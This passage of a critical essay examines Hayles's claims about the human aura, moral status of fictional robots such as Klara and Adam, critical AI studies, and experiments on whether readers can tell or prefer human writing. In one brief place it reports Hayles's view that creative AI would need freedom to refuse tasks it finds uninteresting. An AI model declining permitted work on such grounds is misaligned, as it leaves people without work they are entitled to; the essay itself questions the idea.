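Stenseke (2022), in *The Morality of Artificial Friends in Ishiguro's Klara and the Sun*, asks what this means for Klara herself. He finds two views of moral status in the novel, one based on what a being is like inside and the other on how people see it. He concludes that, whatever Klara is like inside, her status ultimately depends on people's views of her, including their beliefs about consciousness.

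This seems right as a description of the story, and it means that Ishiguro does deal with Klara's status, by showing who decides it. As a moral rule, it would be bleak. Josie is special because people love her, but by the end hardly anyone seems to love Klara, so by Klara's own rule she isn't very special. Readers who can't accept this have to believe, as Turing does, that Klara's feelings matter whether or not anyone cares about them. Hayles is right that Ishiguro never states this principle, but he gives readers a strong reason to want it.

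### What a novel can show

Newitz and Ishiguro can settle the hardest question, whether a robot is conscious, by writing down the robot's thoughts. Readers know that Paladin and Klara are conscious in a way that nobody could know about a real robot. McEwan limits readers to Charlie's point of view, and Charlie thinks that Adam's inner life "couldn't be ours to verify". McEwan's character Turing is sure that Adam has an inner life, but Hayles is too quick to assume that Turing speaks for McEwan.

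So readers can use the novels to test a conditional claim, such as whether paying for a conscious robot would give the owner a right to destroy it, but not as evidence about machines. Most readers will say no, which is useful to know because ownership seemed like a good reason to Charlie. The novels also show how people adjust their beliefs about a robot's mind to suit themselves. When Miranda wants Charlie to stop being angry, she says Adam is no more conscious than a vibrator. Charlie, who wants to stay angry, notices that he needs Adam to have motives and feelings.

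Sympathy doesn't reliably show who is conscious, though. Paladin takes part in a massacre at a solar farm, and many readers will still side with the robot because they can read its thoughts. A skilled novelist could create the same sympathy for an object with no mind at all. Hayles warns critics about a similar mistake with GPT-3, whose fluent sentences suggest a speaker who isn't there. In her later essay on language models, she says that these programs have access to selfhood only from the outside, through human writing. Novelists have even less to draw on when they imagine robot selves, since no robot selves exist for them to read about.

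In *Rethinking Cognition*, a Love & Philosophy podcast interview, Hayles calls anthropomorphism inevitable because people think with human brains. But she objects to anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are superior to other species and may therefore dominate them.

### The enlarged aura

The proposal takes up barely a page. Hayles wants to separate aura from human dominance and superiority and extend it to conscious robots, "if ever they emerge", and to animals, as animal lovers already do when they treat animals as "unique beings for which no imitation or substitution would be acceptable". She also wants aura to include a "biophilic orientation" to the planet's cognitive capacities, with respect for cognition wherever it occurs, "in humans, animals, plants, or computational media".

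These extensions have different grounds. Robots would qualify by being conscious, while plants and computers would deserve respect for interpreting information. For animals, the only support Hayles offers is that some people love them and find them irreplaceable. Klara gives the same answer about Josie, in the novel that Hayles thinks avoids the issue, and it has the same weakness here, because it depends on someone loving the particular animal. It would cover many dogs but hardly any battery hens. Turing's appeal to consciousness would protect the hens too, if they are conscious, but then it is hard to see what the word "aura" adds.

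Irreplaceability is even harder to establish for software. Two running copies of GPT-3 are like two prints from Benjamin's photographic plate, and neither is the authentic one. A conscious program might be just as easy to copy. Paladin's memories are files, and Klara's mind can supposedly be moved to another body. That would make her about as transferable as Capaldi thinks Josie is.

Hayles could reply that a robot becomes unique through its history, as a painting does when it ages and changes hands. Adam is one of 25 robots in his batch, but he is the only one who has lived with Charlie and Miranda. Two copies of one mind would also start to differ as soon as they had different experiences. But just after the copying, they would share the same past, so destroying one would lose almost nothing unique. If both could suffer, hurting either would still be wrong, so irreplaceability, which explains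 why people grieve, doesn't explain why cruelty is wrong.

### Guardians of all cognition

The 2023 essay doesn't say whether respect for "computational media" covers programs like GPT-3. Hayles's later argument that language models have real cognition implies that they are already owed respect, even if they are not conscious. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 649*, she says deterministic mechanisms don't have cognition, but according to the description of Disintegrator's *LONGUE DURÉE II Pt. 1 (w/ N. Katherine Hayles)* (2026), bacteria, algorithms and ecosystems all do.

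It is much less clear what that respect would involve. It can't be the protection that Turing wants for Adam, because that depends on sentience. The nearest thing to a practical suggestion comes from Hayles's 2025 book *Bacteria to AI*, which includes a version of the essay as a chapter. In a review of the same title, Larsen (2026) reports Hayles's view that creative AI would need the freedom to turn down a task it finds uninteresting. But this freedom is meant to get more creative work out of the program, and people could want that without thinking they owed the program anything.

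Respect for all cognition also gives no guidance when two cognitive beings are in conflict. By Hayles's criteria, a patient with tuberculosis and the bacteria in the patient's lungs are both cognitive. Hayles would surely give the patient antibiotics. To explain why, she would have to say that some beings' interests count for more than others', and she never says how to decide whose do.

In *Bacteria to AI*, Hayles still gives humans a special role. Larsen quotes her as asking people to see themselves as guardians responsible for "the welfare of all cognitive beings, biological as well as technical". In 2023 she had listed the right to claim stewardship over other species among the parts of the human aura that the novels subvert. Guardianship is close to stewardship, although she now describes it as a duty. The abstract of Hayles (2025), in the same book, gives as a reason that humans are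 driving the planet toward catastrophe but are also the only species that can act on a global scale to prevent it.

Hayles has also become more explicit about what sets humans apart. In The Good Robot's *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), she says that no other species can write a symphony, construct a mathematical proof or send a rocket to the moon. She sees the central problem as how to acknowledge this without losing respect for other cognitive beings. Her examples distinguish humans from animals better than from machines, since she says elsewhere that language models have also produced proofs.

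The word "welfare" is easier to apply to plants than to programs. A plant can do well or badly even if it feels nothing, because it can grow, sicken and die. Hayles says in her Good Robot interview that all organisms strive to go on living. For a language model that isn't conscious, it is hard to say what would count as doing badly. She told unSILOed Podcast that computers seem to be evolving toward the biological purpose of survival, which might eventually give the word some meaning for programs.

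Her view of machine consciousness has also shifted. In 2023 she was not persuaded it would ever be possible. In April 2025 she told Damiani that if GPT-4.5 was closer to being conscious than anything before it, conscious synthetic intelligence might not be far off. She also said that consciousness has many gradations and that it is a mistake to think a being either has it or doesn't. If so, there may be no clear moment when conscious robots "emerge" and qualify for aura, and people will have to decide how to treat them while as unsure as Charlie was.

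## The essay's place in critical AI studies and the objections to it

Hayles's essay came out in "Critical AI: A Field in Formation", a special issue of *American Literature* edited by Rita Raley and Jennifer Rhee, both professors of English. In their introduction, "Critical AI" (2023), they describe a field whose members learn how machine learning works, with hands-on practice where possible, and use that knowledge to criticize it. They think the term "AI" is misleading but keep it as a name for an arrangement of technology, companies, habits and beliefs.

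Their opening example is the artist Anna Ridler, who spent three months in the Netherlands photographing thousands of tulips. She labeled the pictures by hand ("dead", "some stripes"), exhibited them as an artwork, and then used them to train an image generator. Most training data, by contrast, comes from unknown people, such as the anonymous online workers who helped build ImageNet, the database behind much of modern image recognition.

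The editors end with five lines of inquiry:

- the history of AI, as a corrective to talk about the present and a wonderful future
- the human, including who counts as human and who doesn't
- knowledge, and how AI systems classify the world
- rhetoric and aesthetics, especially works that use machine learning to comment on it
- interpretability, or what it would take to explain why a system produced a given result

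They also say in a note that the issue reflects the situation before August 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the issue appeared the following June. Hayles's one mention of ChatGPT must therefore be a late addition, and GPT-3 was no longer the state of the art by the time most readers saw her describe it that way.

### Where Hayles fits

Raley and Rhee treat Hayles as a forerunner. They list *How We Became Posthuman* among the books literary scholars probably already know, and *Unthought* as an influence on later theories of machine thinking. Her 2023 essay belongs mainly to their second and fourth lines of inquiry. It also does what they ask of the field, since it explains how GPT-3 works before saying how to read it.

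Hayles pays much less attention to the field's other concerns. The editors' survey includes a lot of work on corporations, exploited labor, environmental costs and discrimination, including the case of a hiring platform that weeded out women's résumés. Hayles mentions only briefly that OpenAI keeps GPT-3's code to itself and makes users apply for access. In her companion essay she tells critics to look for bias, among other things, but she doesn't discuss it in this one.

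Hayles does discuss ownership and labor, but through the novels. In *Klara and the Sun*, Josie's father has moved to an armed community of white former professionals who lost their jobs, and another character says it sounds a little fascistic. Hayles notes this and hears an echo of Donald Trump's "very fine people" in the father's description of his neighbors. She also points out that Ishiguro only briefly shows the poorer people who lost their jobs to automation. A similar complaint applies to her own essay, which leaves out the people who wrote and prepared GPT-3's training text.

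The editors also differ from Hayles on authorship. They think people, training data, prompts and output are now so entangled that nobody can really settle whose words a machine text contains. They worry about responsibility, and their example is a model trained on a far-right message board. Hayles wants to know what kind of thing produced a text, which is worth knowing, but a reader who learns that a language model wrote a racist post still doesn't know whom to blame for it.

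One artwork in the introduction shows that machine text need not be so anonymous. Stephanie Dinkins trained a conversational program, *Not the Only One*, on oral histories from herself, her aunt and her niece. Anyone who talks to it can name the three women whose speech it draws on, while nobody could name all the people whose writing GPT-3 draws on.

### Elam and the unequal human

Michele Elam of Stanford also writes about GPT-3 in her essay for the special issue, "Poetry Will Not Optimize". Her main example is a text GPT-3 produced from a prompt based on Maya Angelou's "Still I Rise", a poem in which a Black woman rises out of "history's shame". Elam argues that GPT-3 predicts language without reference to history, which she calls algorithmic ahistoricity, and that this can make such a poem senseless.

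Hayles and Elam both think something is missing from GPT-3's text, but they disagree about what. For Hayles it is bodily knowledge. But hands and eyes would not teach a robot what slavery has to do with Angelou's poem. A program trained on enough text might explain the connection quite well, so the problem Elam raises isn't always a lack of information either. Part of the problem is that Angelou was speaking from within that history, and the program has no place in it.

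Elam's *Signs Taken for Wonders* (2022) also raises a question about the phrase "human aura." Elam argues that AI relies on narrow models of the human that have racialized measures of achievement and progress built in. She praises some artists of color who treat race and gender as changing social processes instead of data points. Hayles mostly writes as if all human beings had the same aura until machines came along. But slaveholders and colonizers denied that many people were unique or had inner lives, so those people had much less of an aura to lose.

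Hayles knows this history and has discussed Locke and slavery in an interview. Her wish to separate aura from dominance would also help, since people have used claims of superiority against other people as well as animals. Still, it is odd to extend the aura to robots that don't exist without first asking whether it ever covered all of humanity.

### Is the AI mind alien?

The introduction has an appendix of short statements by scholars in the field. In one of them, David Berry of the University of Sussex warns against treating AIs as independent participants in social life, with a "life force" or an "alien" nature that determines how people live. He calls this magical thinking. In his view, AI serves the needs of capitalism, and critics should ask who owns and controls "the means of cognition".

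Hayles calls the AI mind "profoundly alien", but she means alien to people's intuitive know-how. An endnote contrasts this know-how with the step-by-step knowledge that engineers used to build GPT-3. She means that people have no feel for how the program works, even though they made it. That seems true, and it doesn't imply that AI has a will of its own. Berry's warning is a stronger objection to her picture of simulations invading human territory.

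Other contributors to the appendix are closer to Hayles. M. Beatrice Fazi wants to study computation as a possible kind of thought in its own right, without measuring it against brains. Luciana Parisi complains that literature and culture "repress alien intelligence" by seeing machines through the eyes of a master. I don't expect the field to settle this by choosing a side, and it probably doesn't have to. Explaining why GPT-3's joke about the shoggoth falls flat takes different evidence from showing who makes money from the model, so critics can study both its attention mechanism and OpenAI's shareholders.

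### Readers who stop asking

In December 1960 a German youth magazine printed a Christmas poem under the name "electronus". A Zuse Z22 computer had generated it using a program by Theo Lutz, but the magazine didn't say so until the next issue. One reader complained about modern poets, another didn't understand the poem but felt there was something behind it, and only one recognized it as computer poetry.

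Bajohr (2024), in *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts*, uses this story to show that readers normally assume a human wrote the text and wanted to say something. He expects language models to turn this assumption into a constant doubt. He thinks people can't put up with constant doubt, so they may eventually stop caring whether a human wrote a text and attend only to what it says. He calls texts read this way "post-artificial".

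Hayles tells critics not to adopt the null strategy of ignoring where a text came from, but Bajohr thinks ordinary readers will in effect adopt it anyway. He expects this to happen first with texts like weather forecasts and marketing copy, and later with formulaic fiction. Readers may care about the origin of other literature for longer, and "guaranteed human-made" could become a selling point, as "handmade" is for pottery. The human aura would then survive partly as a brand, much like the cult of the movie star that Benjamin described.

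Bajohr's forecast is plausible for texts that nobody cares much about. But people do live with permanent doubt about some things. They have been getting fraudulent emails for decades and still want to know who sent them. Bajohr also mentions lawyers' letters and love letters, and it is hard to imagine people no longer caring who wrote a love letter. How much the author matters will probably depend on what the reader wants from the text, whether or not it is literature.

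Bajohr also gives an example that doesn't fit Hayles's account. Around 2011 many people on Twitter enjoyed @horse_ebooks, which seemed to be a broken spam program that produced lines such as "Everything happens so much." Fans were disappointed to learn that a group of artists had written the tweets, because they had liked finding sense where they thought nobody had put any.

In *Modes of Cognition*, Hayles objects that Bajohr overlooks the correlation and inference behind a language model's predictions. She may be right, but this hardly affects his forecast, because readers who can't tell who wrote a text will have the same doubts whatever goes on inside the model.

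Bajohr also objects, in a note, that Hayles ties authorship to intent and readily attributes both to computers. He thinks intent is too low a bar, because the only full social agents we know are humans, who have many other qualities. His criticism is hard to reconcile with the passages in which Hayles denies that there is anyone in GPT-3 to feel resentment. But he is right that authorship involves more than intent. Readers expect an author to stand by the text, and a court can hold the author responsible for it.

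### Does the crisis assume that language is a formula?

John Cayley, a poet who writes with computer programs, rejects Hayles's whole account of how people and machines are connected. His essay *Literary Texts as Cognitive Codependents* (2026) is mainly about her theory of "cognitive assemblages", in which humans and computers share the work of interpretation. Cayley thinks computers don't interpret at all, because they handle words as formal symbols, which become language only when someone reads them.

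Cayley illustrates this with a short program he wrote that loads its own code, breaks it into words and prints 256 of them more or less at random. The output gave him new thoughts about the philosopher Henri Bergson, whom he was reading at the time, but the program did none of the thinking. Cayley says that he and the program are "codependent" because he needs it to produce the words and has to treat them as language to get anything out of them.

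He also quotes Hayles's phrase about a "crisis of representation created by the subversion of the human aura". In his view, calling this a crisis assumes that formal rules can also fully describe and explain human language, which she would need to prove. If they can't, then machine text and human text are different things despite looking alike.

The phrase, though, comes from Hayles's discussion of Adam's prediction in *Machines Like Me* that most literature will become obsolete. She says the novel anticipates the crisis without fully confronting it. She isn't claiming that a formula could produce everything in human language. Her own definition of the crisis depends on machines and people being built very differently, which is close to Cayley's own view.

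Cayley describes a mistake that Hayles also warns against in her 2023 essay. Because a program's output and human language both take the form of text, people wrongly conclude that the output is human language. His objection works better against her later claim that language models have real cognition.

Even there, some of his arguments are hasty. He doubts that the words in a language model's output are "really there", because the model assembles them from tokens that are often shorter than words. But printed words consist of letters, and nobody thinks this makes them unreal. His more serious argument is that a trained model is a fixed set of numbers and doesn't live through time, whereas a person who tells a story does so at a moment that will never come back. This difference is real, but it isn't clear that it prevents a model from producing a good story.

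Cayley recommends Kyle Booten's *Gyms* (2025), in which software prompts the poet instead of the other way around. Booten prints the software's words in green and his own in black. Readers of *Pharmako-AI* must similarly trust the typeface to show which words are the software's, but Booten makes the difference between his words and the software's part of the book's point.

### Words on a beach

The literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels gave a more drastic answer long before GPT-3. In "Against Theory" (1982), they imagine someone walking on a beach who finds a stanza by Wordsworth written in the sand. Then a wave washes up and leaves the next stanza. The walker might suppose that the sea is alive, or that someone is playing a trick. But if the marks are an accident, Knapp and Michaels say, they only look like words. They argue that a text means what its author intended,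 so without an intention there is nothing to interpret.

As Bajohr notes, they already applied the argument to computers, and *Critical Inquiry* returned to it in a 2023 forum on language models. If they are right and GPT-3 has no intentions, its output is not a text, and Hayles's hope that GPT-3's writing could enrich the literary canon would make no sense because there would be no writing to include.

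But GPT-3 is not much like the sea. If waves left a stanza of Wordsworth in the sand, it would be an extraordinary coincidence, whereas GPT-3's sentences resemble meaningful ones because people wrote and meant the sentences it learned from. Someone also types the prompt, picks one reply out of several and publishes it, and may well mean something by doing so.

None of this gives the program an intention of its own. Knapp and Michaels could say that a new sentence doesn't inherit a meaning from old ones, and on their theory the problem with GPT-3's remark about seeing foxes and raccoons is simply that nobody was saying it. Hayles can accept that and still do much of what she proposes. When she traces a line in the shoggoth joke back to Neil Armstrong, she treats the output as evidence of where it came from, which she can do whether or not the joke means anything. It is harder to see how the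 output could join the canon if she accepts their view.

### What a label changes

These arguments all assume that readers care whether a person wrote what they are reading. Experiments can test this, and can separately test whether readers can tell. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five by ChatGPT in that poet's style. The participants identified the source correctly 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death* criticizes the website that supplied the human poems, which describes Audre Lorde as a writer of "often angry poetry". The criticism is a reason not to generalize the result to all poetry, but the participants still couldn't tell these poems apart.

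Expert readers do better, at least with ordinary AI prose. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) asked writers from graduate writing programs and three AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 159 expert and lay readers compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from prompts alone, the experts strongly preferred the human versions. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI versions, with odds ratios of 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 1.87 for quality, where 1 would mean no preference.

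Detection software flagged 97 percent of the first set of AI passages but only 3 percent of the second. So the telltale signs came from how people had set up the models, and more training removed most of them. This case is closer to what Benjamin described than most machine text is, because each retrained model imitated one particular writer.

Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, tested how labeling a passage as human or AI writing affects judgments of it. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. Some of their 556 participants saw the passages without labels, some with correct labels, and some with the labels switched. The researchers found a bias of 13.7 percentage points in favor of whatever was labeled as human.

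This is fairly good evidence that readers value a human author for reasons outside the text, since switching the labels doesn't change the words. Authenticity in Benjamin's sense also depends on where a thing came from. But the effect is moderate, and it may not be about aura. Some participants may have expected AI writing to be bad, and a label naming a careless human writer might have put them off too.

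Haverals and Martin also ran the test on 13 AI models and found a bias of 34.3 points toward the human label, two and a half times as large as people's. The models probably learned this bias from human writing or from the people who trained them. If so, they learned to attach prestige to human authorship as part of learning language.

### Reception

Critics have engaged less with Hayles's claims about aura than with her work on cognition and authorship. Cayley quotes the 2023 essay once, while making an argument about cognitive assemblages, and Bajohr's note on authorship cites her companion essay instead. The essay reached new readers through *Bacteria to AI*, as part of a much larger theory of cognition. That book also covers bacteria, plants and ecosystems, so its reviewers have had more to discuss than the three novels.
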